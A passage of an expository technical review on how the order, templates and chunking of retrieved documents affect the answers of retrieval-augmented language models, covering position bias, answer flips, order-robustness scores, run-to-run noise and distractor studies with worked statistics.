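# How the presentation of retrieved documents changes language models' answers

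## How retrieved documents enter a prompt and how sensitivity is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions by searching for documents and adding them to a language model's prompt. This lets the model use text that was not in its training data, such as a company's internal manuals or last week's news. The two main parts of a RAG system are the retriever, which searches a collection of documents and ranks the results, and the reader, which is the language model that answers from them.

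Ordinary software between the retriever and the model turns the ranked list of documents into text for the prompt. The software's developer chooses the order of the documents, the labels and separators around them, and where to cut long ones. These are called presentation choices because they concern how the retrieved text reaches the model, not which facts the retriever found. Language models sometimes give a different answer when the same documents appear in a different order, though a person usually would not. Researchers have spent several years measuring how often this happens, working out why, and trying to prevent it.

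### One question, from search to prompt

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) asked a RAG system questions such as "Who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*?" (a British police drama). The reference answer is Polly Walker. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical pipeline in enough detail to follow such a question through it.

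They split a copy of Wikipedia, some 6 million articles, into 20 million chunks by cutting each article at its blank lines. The system indexes, retrieves and shows each chunk as a separate document. Where to cut is already a presentation choice, because if an article names the character in one paragraph and the actress in the next, a cut between them leaves no single chunk that answers the question.

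Systems that retrieve web pages face an even earlier choice about format, because the pages arrive as HTML. Most systems convert them to plain text. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that this conversion can lose structure. For example, a cast table may become a list of names that no longer makes clear who plays whom.

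The retriever then scores every chunk against the question. Cao and colleagues used two retrievers. BM25, a long-established formula, gives higher scores to chunks that share words with the question. The other, a dense retriever, converts the question and each chunk into vectors and compares their directions. Both retrievers rank the chunks, and the system keeps the highest-ranked chunks (between 5 and 100 in their tests). Ideally, one of these is a gold document, meaning a retrieved document that contains the correct answer. Others will be distractors, which look relevant but do not contain the answer, such as a page about another character in the same series.

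Retrieved documents usually enter the prompt in rank order. Some developers reverse the list so that the best match comes last, next to the question. Others add a reranker, a second model that rescores and reorders the documents. Cao and colleagues tried all three arrangements.

The template comes last. Their template opens with the heading "Retrieved Documents:", puts "Document 1:", "Document 2:" and so on above each text, leaves a blank line after each, and ends with the question. Ning's template gave each document's identifier, its web address and at most 1,200 characters of its text. A developer can also return the documents as the output of a search tool instead of placing them in the user's message.

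How to interpret a changed answer depends on whether the change in presentation kept the information intact. Reordering the documents or changing the separator keeps every word of every document, so a different answer points to a weakness in the model. There are small exceptions, such as when two chunks of the same article refer to each other and their order carries some meaning. Chunking, truncating and stripping markup can all remove a fact or separate it from its context, so a different answer may be reasonable. A date or web address in a label adds information that the model may be right to use.

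Studies that alter a document's text have to check that its meaning survived. In their SURE framework, Yang and colleagues used a language model to confirm that the original and altered documents each followed from the other, then checked that the answer string was still present. As a related precaution, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) records failures separately for preprocessing, retrieval, packing (joining documents into a prompt) and generation, so that a badly cut document is not counted as a failure of the model that generates the answer.

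### Why order can affect the computation

The reader receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector of numbers for each token and updates every vector in each layer. Attention moves information between tokens, so each token's update includes a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend on how well the tokens' contents match and, in most current models, on how far apart the tokens are.

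Most of these readers also have a causal mask, which restricts each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt contains document 1, then document 2, then the question. Document 1 can affect the vectors for document 2, but document 2 cannot affect the vectors for document 1. Both documents can affect the vectors for the question. Swapping the documents reverses the dependence between them, so the step that produces the answer receives different vectors.

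### The ideal of order invariance

Let $q$ be a question and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the retrieved documents. A permutation $\pi$ is one way of ordering them, and the template $\phi$ turns the question and the ordered documents into a prompt:

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, s_{\pi(2)}, \dots, s_{\pi(K)}).$$

If $f$ is the reader, order invariance requires

$$f(x_\pi) = f(x_{\pi'}) \quad \text{for every pair of permutations } \pi, \pi'.$$

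The notation follows *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which requires only that the average score over a whole test set stay about the same from one order to another. That condition is weaker than the one used here, because many individual answers can change while the average stays about the same. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the requirement to each question separately, as here, but requires approximate rather than strict equality.

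Any comparison of answers has to define "the same answer" and tolerate some differences. Ning sent each prompt to a model twice and compared the two replies. After routine clean-up of the text, 74.8% of the pairs still differed in wording, but only 10.9% differed in the fact they stated, as judged by a second model.

Nobody can test the ideal on every order of a long list. Five documents have 120 orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than $10^{18}$. Experiments therefore sample a few orders, and a reader that gives the same answer for all of them might still change it under an untested order. Invariance also does not imply correctness, since a reader that replied "I don't know" to everything would satisfy the equation.

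Position bias and permutation sensitivity are both departures from the ideal, and they are easy to confuse. Position bias is a systematic tendency to use text in some parts of the prompt more than in others. A reader with this bias might do best when the gold document comes first. Permutation sensitivity is any change in the answer when the same documents appear in a different order, whether or not the reader favours a position. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by giving readers five documents with the gold document always first. The other four can be arranged in 24 orders, and the answers varied with the order. A preference for gold documents at the front could not have caused this variation, because the gold document never moved.

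The distinction also appears in work on models that rank documents instead of answering from them. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) uses one score for how often documents from each input position end up near the top of the output and another for how well the rankings from different input orders agree.

### Spread, flips and retrieval order robustness

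The simplest measure is the spread, which Li and colleagues define as accuracy at the gold document's best position minus accuracy at its worst. If a reader scores 70% with the gold document first, 61% with it in the middle and 68% with it last, the spread is 9 percentage points. The measure suits controlled placement experiments, in which the researcher chooses the other documents and where the gold document goes among them.

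A small spread between the best and worst positions can arise by chance, because noisy scores differ even when position has no effect. Li and colleagues used five positions and 500 questions per language. In a test of that size, if 50 questions each had an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly at every position, and the results for the other 450 never changed, the measured spread would average about 1.6 percentage points.

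A spread also says little about individual questions. For that, researchers count answer flips: questions whose answer turns from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when only the presentation changes. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip. It is worth splitting into losses (right to wrong) and gains (wrong to right), since the change in accuracy is simply gains minus losses. Here is a reader on four questions, with the same documents in two orders:

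| Question | Order A | Order B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | no flip |
| 2 | right | wrong | loss |
| 3 | wrong | right | gain |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | no flip |

Accuracy is 50% both times, so the difference between the orders is zero. Half the answers flipped.

Real systems behave this way too. Ning kept the reader and template fixed and enlarged the searchable collection. This changes retrieval rather than presentation, but flips are counted the same way. Of 800 comparisons, 46 went from matching the reference answer to not matching it and 34 went the other way, so accuracy fell by only 1.5 points even though one answer in ten had flipped. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another. These are not flips under the definition above, but some authors count any change of answer as a flip, so published flip rates are not always comparable.

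Spread and flip rate have an exact relation, which Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derived for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. The same arithmetic works for gold documents. Put the gold document at each of $K$ positions in turn, and let $C$ be the share of questions that the reader gets right every time, $F$ the share that flip, and $h_j$ the accuracy on those flipping questions when the gold document is at position $j$. Then accuracy at position $j$ is

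$$A_j = C + F h_j,$$

and the spread is $F$ times the gap between the largest and smallest $h_j$. It can never exceed the flip rate. A 9-point spread thus guarantees that at least 9% of questions flip, whereas a spread of zero guarantees nothing, because the flips may cancel.

Ok and colleagues also point out that accuracy limits flipping. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer, so a reader that averages 95% accuracy over three orders can flip on at most 15% of questions. Part of a strong model's apparent stability therefore comes from this limit.

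Under realistic retrieval, where the prompt holds whatever a working retriever returned, there may be several gold documents or none, and "the position of the gold document" stops making sense. Cao and colleagues defined retrieval order robustness (ROR) for this situation, as part of a benchmark with real search results. For each question, take the reader's scores under the different orders and compute their standard deviation $\sigma_q$. Over $N$ questions,

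$$\text{ROR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\,(1 - 2\sigma_q).$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the factor of 2 makes ROR run from 0 to 1. An ROR of 1 means no question's score depended on the order. In the four-question table, questions 1 and 4 contribute 1 each and questions 2 and 3 contribute 0, so the ROR is 0.5. The published figures also average over the number of retrieved documents and over the two retrievers.

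With three orders the numbers are less obvious. A flipped question has scores such as 1, 1, 0. Their mean is 2/3 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/9}$, or about 0.471, so the question contributes $1 - 0.943$, about 0.06. The pattern 1, 0, 0 gives the same value. If a share $p$ of the questions flip, then

$$\text{ROR} = 1 - 0.943\,p,$$

and an ROR of 0.85 means that about 16% of them do. That is a good deal less reassuring than "85% robust" sounds.

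The conversion holds only for right-or-wrong scoring with three orders. If all 120 orders of five documents were tested, a question that failed in just one order would flip and still contribute about 0.82. ROR values from experiments with different numbers of orders are therefore not directly comparable.

### Why identical prompts need repeating

Language models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, but all three measures treat a changed answer as related to the change in document order.

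One reason a model can answer the same prompt differently each time is deliberate randomness. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should be deterministic, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

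In practice, identical requests often get different replies. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum can come out slightly differently if the terms are added in another order. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that differences in the last digit can decide which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab argued that this dependence on batches is the main reason replies differ, an argument that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out at more length. Their remedy was a set of routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and Willison (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model ran deterministically with them. Customers of a commercial model generally cannot choose such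 routines.

The size of this noise varies widely between systems. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 function-calling tasks ten times each at temperature zero on three models. Only one, three and four tasks respectively changed between pass and fail. Ok and colleagues got very different results from three closed OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the identical prompt was repeated and 1.6% when the options were reordered. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often under reordering (21.0%) than under repetition (16.8%). Even for that model, attributing every change under reordering to the order would overstate the 4.2-point excess fivefold. The study reordered answer options rather than documents, but this noise is not specific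 to options.

Running each prompt at least twice shows how often answers change when the prompt does not, and this rate can be subtracted from the disagreement between conditions. In Ning's experiment, answers from the small and the large collection disagreed 21.1% of the time. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 10.9% of the time, which leaves about 10.3 points for the change of collection. Ning also used a stricter measure, counting questions where both runs agreed within each condition but differed between conditions, and found 40 out of 400.

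The baseline has to involve as many calls as the test, because three calls have more chances to disagree than two. Whenever a question flips over three orders, two of the three pairs of calls disagree. An ROR of 0.85, where 16% of questions flip, therefore corresponds to 10.6% disagreement between pairs of calls. A model whose repeated runs disagreed about correctness that often would get an ROR of 0.85 even if document order had no effect. Cao and colleagues ran each setup once and acknowledge that temperature zero does not make proprietary models deterministic, so their scores for those models include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation.

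Retrieval can also vary between runs. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated answers drawn from Reddit, reports that most run-to-run variation came from retrieval. For large communities, when two runs found the same set of sources, 89.6% of the pairs had nearly identical text. The problem is worse when the model plans its own searches. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) observes that the same query can then lead to different retrieval steps on each run. A test of presentation should therefore use the same saved documents in every condition.

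Repetition is the minimum control, and Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue for a stricter one. When they changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, 14.9% of a model's answers changed, but paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. An experiment on the position of the gold document could likewise include prompts in which only the distractors move. If those prompts change just as many answers, the model is sensitive to document order in general rather than to the gold document's position in particular.

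Order can affect a model's answers even when the noise level is low. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Two judges already in commercial use gave highly repeatable verdicts, with test-retest reliability above 0.95, but had a severe position bias.

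## Experiments that move one answer-bearing document

The most direct way to test for position bias is to change only where the answer-bearing document appears in the prompt. For the *Line of Duty* question, the cast page might come first in one prompt, tenth in another and last in a third, always among the same nineteen pages about other dramas.

Many studies add two reference scores. The closed-book score is measured with no documents and shows how many questions the model can answer from memory. The model tends to answer these questions correctly wherever the gold document is, so a high closed-book score can hide some of the position bias. The gold-only score is measured with only the gold document in the prompt.

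### The original test

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, made this design standard. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. A dense retriever supplied the distractors, which were the highest-ranked Wikipedia chunks containing none of the accepted answers. These stayed in rank order while the gold document moved. A reply counted as right if it contained an accepted answer. The prompts held 10, 20 or 30 documents. With 20, accuracy in percent was as follows:

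| Model | Closed-book | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve the paper is known for. Its accuracy fell 22 points as the gold document moved from first place to tenth, then recovered 9 points when the document came last. With the gold document tenth, the model did slightly worse than with no documents. The prompt may have contributed to this by telling the model to use only the search results, which may have kept it from giving answers it knew from training.

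The other curves are less U-shaped. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points. LongChat-13B did much better with the gold document first but gained little from having it last.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's spread grew with the number of documents, from 15.6 points with 10 to 22.0 with 20. A version with a longer context window had a spread of 22.9 points with 30. Even 30 documents came to only about 4,400 tokens, which is a short prompt by current standards.

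Larger models were not reliably less biased by document position at the time. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version was more accurate only when the answer was near the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion versions had a U-shaped curve, with higher accuracy when the answer was near the start or the end. The gap between the best and worst positions was 20 points for the 13-billion base model, and further training on instructions and human feedback reduced it to 10. GPT-4 scored higher than every other model on a sample of 500 questions but also had a U-shaped curve.

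One possible explanation for the U-shaped curve is that models learn from their training text to expect search results in order of relevance. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the distractors and telling the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold document came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the curve was still U-shaped.

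"Lost in the Middle" also reports a test with no natural language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. With 300 pairs, the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position for that model.

Models solved this task almost perfectly when the request appeared both before and after the pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 100% with 300 pairs. The causal mask may explain this, because a model can only use the request while processing the pairs if the request comes before them. The same change had little effect on questions about documents, helping slightly when the gold document came first and hurting slightly when it came later.

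### Random and hard distractors

Liu and colleagues repeated their test with random Wikipedia passages as distractors. Accuracy rose, as expected when the gold document is often the only one that shares words with the question, but it still depended on that document's position.

Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, got a different result with shorter prompts of 5 or 10 documents. They placed the gold document at each position in turn. With random distractors, Llama-2-7B, Solar-10.7B and Mixtral-8x7B showed no significant position bias, but the smaller TinyLlama-1.1B did. On one dataset, Mixtral scored higher with random documents around the gold document than with the gold document alone. Cuconasu and colleagues had reported a similar benefit from irrelevant documents in 2024.

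With hard distractors from a BM25 search, all four models now had a significant position bias, and its direction depended on the model. In five-document prompts built from Google questions, moving the gold document from first place to last lowered Llama-2's score by about 12% and raised Mixtral's by about 7%. With random distractors, the same move changed their scores by only 1% and 2%.

The middle was not always the worst position. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require two facts, Llama-2 did better with the gold document second, third or fourth than with it first or fifth. A developer who put the best document last because of Mixtral's results could easily have made Llama-2's answers worse.

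### Larger models and other languages

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test on eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. The questions came from MLQA, a multilingual reading dataset, with 500 each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The gold document appeared in places 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. With extended reasoning switched off, the spreads in percentage points were:

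| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
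| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

In English, the spread falls from 6.8 points for the smallest model to between 2.1 and 2.8 for the six largest. Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces position bias, with some outliers.

In Arabic, however, DeepSeek-V4's 6.2 points are close to Qwen3-1.7B's 6.7 and well above Qwen3-8B's 2.3. Averaged over the four languages, DeepSeek-V4 does no better than Qwen3-8B, which has about 200 times fewer parameters. Most of the trend comes from the smallest model's poor result and GPT-5.2's good one.

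The drop from GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point spread to GPT-5.2's 2.1 points may partly reflect a difference in distractors. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were highly ranked search results, whereas Li and colleagues drew GPT-5.2's at random from the dataset. Llama-2-7B also looked almost unbiased when Hutter and colleagues gave it random distractors. Newer models have probably improved, since the models of 2023 kept their bias even with random distractors. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if the distractors were closely related to the question but lacked the answer.

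### How large a spread chance can produce

A spread of 2 points may also be noise. At 70% accuracy, a score from 500 questions has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500}$, or about 2 points. If a researcher drew new questions for each position, the difference between two positions would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Because the spread is the gap between the best and worst of five scores, it would average about 4.8 points even for a reader with no position bias.

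Li and colleagues used the same questions at every position, which removes much of this noise because only flips affect the difference between two positions. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ questions, the standard error of that difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 25 losses and 15 gains on 500 questions, the difference is 2 points and the standard error is 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so a 2-point difference is compatible with no bias even when the questions are the same.

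The noise in the spread over five positions depends on how often the result for a question differs between two positions. If results for any two positions differ by chance on 8% of questions, the average spread is 2.1 points, and one test in twenty gives a spread of more than about 3.5. Noise on that scale could explain the English results of all six larger models, but not those of Qwen3-1.7B. Even if results differed by chance on 20% of questions between any two positions, a spread as large as its 6.8 points would occur in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

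These figures are approximate. If 500 answers were each scored right or wrong, every spread would be a multiple of 0.2. Some published spreads, such as 2.1, are not, so the actual scoring probably differed a little from what this calculation assumes. Li and colleagues don't publish disagreement rates or confidence intervals. They do report that most of the models had a U-shaped curve, which would be surprising if position had no effect. But all the models answered the same questions, so a few awkward prompts could have distorted several curves in the same way.

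In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested 800 of the original 2,655 questions with the gold document in each of ten positions among nine fixed distractors. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled whole questions, keeping each question's ten results together. A small model with the usual attention-based design scored 5.2 points higher with the gold document first than with it in the middle (interval 3.2 to 7.2). Reusing the same questions made this estimate more precise. Two separate samples of 800 questions would have given an interval of almost 5 points either side, leaving the difference barely distinguishable from zero.

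In controls on 200 questions, moving a "sham" gold document between first place and the middle changed accuracy by only 0.5 points, and rearranging the distractors changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points. These results suggest that the larger effect came from the position of the real gold document, not from the disturbance to the prompt.

### Reasoning and very long prompts

Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The curves were flatter, and they describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. They plot these results without giving spreads. In English, at least, there was little bias for thinking mode to remove.

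To find out why reasoning helped, they examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with thinking on than off. They attributed 38% of the improvements to reconciling conflicting documents and 28% to identifying the most relevant one, and could not explain the rest. This analysis concerns higher accuracy, which doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy varies less with the document's position.

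Reasoning protected models less in a harsher test. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. They moved the task itself, not a document needed for it. They tested three models with reasoning on, using other maths problems with worked solutions as filler. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 lost at most 4 points when the problem was in the middle, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points at the longest length.

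When the filler was unanswered problems, the losses were large even at 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68% and Kimi-K2.6 from 98% to 78%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study back to within 4 points of their scores when the problem appeared only at the end. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but a 32-point fall is unlikely to be. The models probably lost track of which problem to solve, which should happen less often in a RAG prompt with a single question at the end.

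Results are more favourable for simple fact-finding in long prompts. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, placed the answer at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long prompts they often did better with it in the middle than at the start, so accuracy tended to rise with depth rather than dip in the middle. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the relevant document was, even when the prompt was near the model's length limit.

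None of these long-prompt tests uses both a realistic set of hard distractors and the newest models. GPT-5.2, which performed best in the 20-document test, is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which Ok and colleagues used in their study of multiple-choice questions.

### Questions that need several documents

Multi-hop questions require facts from more than one document. For example, to find out where the actress who plays Jill Bigelow was born, a reader might need the cast page and then the actress's biography.

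In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) gave models 20 documents, of which two, three or four were gold documents. They tested only eight or nine placements for each type of question, because two gold documents can be placed in 190 ways and four in 4,845. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B generally did better when the gold documents were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually raised the models' accuracy but did not remove the differences between placements.

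Moving two documents apart also moves at least one of them to another part of the prompt, so that experiment could not separate the effect of distance from that of position. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) varied the two separately in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They divided 18 documents into beginning, middle and end blocks of six. On MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-hop questions, changing the distance between two gold documents within a block changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while accuracy differed between blocks by an average of 8.3 points. Documents within a block were at most five places apart, however, so longer distances might still matter.

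They argue that the worse-placed document largely determines the result, and call this the "weakest link effect". Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both gold documents in the beginning block and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. Other results fit the claim less well. Qwen2.5-14B's corresponding scores were 35.7%, 28.2% and 30.1%, the last about halfway between the average of the first two and the weaker block's score.

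Telling the reader models which two documents to use raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both were in the end block. This suggests that much of the loss came from failing to find the documents rather than failing to combine them, although the hint also made the task easier by ruling out the other 16. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B did about as well with the distractors present as with only the two gold documents.

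In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) ran a smaller placement test on MuSiQue with five passages per question. The reader model's answer exactly matched the expected one 54.5% of the time with the relevant passages first, 53.9% with them in the middle and 55.7% with them last. They interpret this as support for the "lost in the middle" effect, but the scores differ by at most 1.8 points and have no error bars.

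Their design also allows little variation in placement. A question that needs four of the five passages has only one distractor, so changing the placement only moves that distractor. The reader model, Flan-T5-XL, is older and processes its input without a causal mask, so the result may not apply to current models.

### Position inside a document

The answer's position within a document might also matter. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the documents in a fixed order and varied whether the answer came near the beginning, middle or end of its document. The study tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3.

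Position made little difference on average when the evidence was correct. On trivia questions, the seven models accessed through an API averaged 90.1% with the answer near the beginning, 89.1% in the middle and 91.5% at the end. These scores are for a "strict" prompt that told the models to trust the documents even when they seemed mistaken.

They then edited the text to support a wrong answer and counted how often each model switched to that answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. Under the strict prompt, the 15 systems switched on average 37.0% of the time with the false answer at the end, 31.4% with it at the beginning and 30.3% with it in the middle. The order was the same on two other datasets. Individual models varied. GPT-5.6 switched about 20% of the time at every position, while Kimi-K3's rate rose from 18.9% at the beginning to 26.1% at the end.

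A closer check on two models, using the same questions at each position, supports only part of this pattern. Under the strict prompt, the models switched 10.9 and 9.6 points more often when the false answer was at the end than when it was in the middle, and neither confidence interval included zero. The differences between the beginning and the middle could be due to chance, as could all the position differences under a "soft" prompt, which let the models rely on their own knowledge.

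How often a model switches to a false answer may be a more sensitive measure of position effects than how often it finds a correct one, though the two are different outcomes. Correct evidence often matches the answer a model would give without it, so accuracy is high at every position and has little room to vary. A false answer changes the reply only if the model gives the text more weight than what it learned in training.

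### One moving document and real prompts

Controlled placement isolates the effect of position well because every prompt contains the same documents. Each distractor shifts by one place when the gold document passes it, but a control like the sham document can show whether this affects the results. The resulting curve still depends on the template. When Behera and colleagues switched templates, the advantage of first place for their attention-based model fell from 7.0 points to 0.5, so a curve measured with one template may not apply to a system that uses another.

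The standard test also has exactly one gold document, unlike many real searches. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested the effect of adding a second, using 240 questions about images, ten retrieved passages and the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model scored 9.2 points higher with one gold passage in first place than with two in fifth and tenth place (interval 4.2 to 14.6).

A spread also does not account for how often the gold document appears in each position, and a good retriever usually ranks it near the top. If it came first half the time and otherwise fell equally often in places 5, 10, 15 and 20, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores from the 20-document test would give an average accuracy of 66.6%. Reversing the list would reduce that to about 61.9%, a drop of less than 5 points, compared with a spread of 22 points.

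## Experiments that reorder real search results

In a realistic retrieval experiment, the researcher accepts whatever the retriever returns and changes only the order. The top five results of a real search for the actress who plays Jill Bigelow might include a cast page and a newspaper review that both name Polly Walker, along with an interview with somebody else from *Line of Duty*. The search would rarely return one cast page and nineteen pages about other dramas. A search for another question might return nothing useful.

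Real search results may contain no gold document or several, which tends to shrink the average effect of position. Reordering cannot move the evidence to a better place if there is no gold document, and if there are several, one may be in a good place whatever the order. Suppose 70% of prompts contain exactly one gold document, and accuracy on those prompts varies by 4 percentage points with its position. If order made no difference to the other prompts, the spread over the whole test would be 2.8 points.

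When a question needs several facts, retrieval often returns only some of them. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that similarity search retrieved at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it retrieved all the required chunks. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, measured a similar gap on long PDFs, which they searched as page images. One retriever, ColPali, ranked 85.2% of the gold pages in its top three when the evidence was on a single page, but 70.0% when it was spread over two or more.

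In real search results, the most misleading documents often match the question very well, so strong distractors gather near the top along with the gold documents. A rule that moves high-ranked documents to a favoured position therefore moves both kinds there.

### Measuring how distracting a document is

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, built their study around this problem. To grade distractors, they used a measure that Amiraz and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. The model receives a question $q$ and one passage $p$ that does not contain the answer. The prompt tells it to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

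$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

A passage with a score above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor and one below 0.2 as a weak distractor. The score depends on the model as well as the passage, since one model may abstain where another guesses. It also doesn't distinguish a model misled by the passage from one that ignored the instruction and answered correctly from memory.

Cuconasu and colleagues applied the measure to questions from three public datasets, using four retrieval pipelines: BM25 and a dense retriever called BGE, each with and without a reranker. With the dense retriever, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results. The pipelines that found more gold documents also returned more distracting ones. The paper concludes that these passages lower accuracy on more than 60% of questions, but the measurement shows only that the model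 would have attempted an answer from such a passage alone.

### One hard distractor and one gold document

A controlled experiment tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,500 questions. When a single gold document appeared among nine weak distractors, accuracy followed the familiar U-shaped curve and varied by about 5 points depending on the gold document's position.

They then removed the gold document and placed a hard distractor at different positions in the same kind of prompt. The model attempted an answer 36–44% of the time when the distractor was near the beginning or end, and 28–34% of the time when it was in the middle. So the positions that helped the model use a gold document also made it more likely to be misled by a distractor.

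The last controlled test put both in one prompt of five documents. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Hard distractor | Gold 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Adding the hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Its position had a smaller effect. Moving the distractor from third place to fifth lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 points when the gold document was first or second, but raised it by 0.8 points when the gold document was fourth.

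One of their examples shows such a flip. The question was "When did the united states host the last olympics?" and the reference answer was 2002, the year of the Salt Lake City Winter Games. The gold document stayed in second place. With a page about the Summer Olympics in fifth place, Qwen answered that the last Summer Games in the United States were in Atlanta in 1996. With that page in third place, it answered 2002. The wrong answer was a true statement, but it addressed only the Summer Games, the subject of the distractor.

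### Five ways to arrange the same results

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues used a new sample of 1,500 questions and gave four reader models the top five passages from each search. They compared ranked, reversed and random order with two strategies based on the controlled results.

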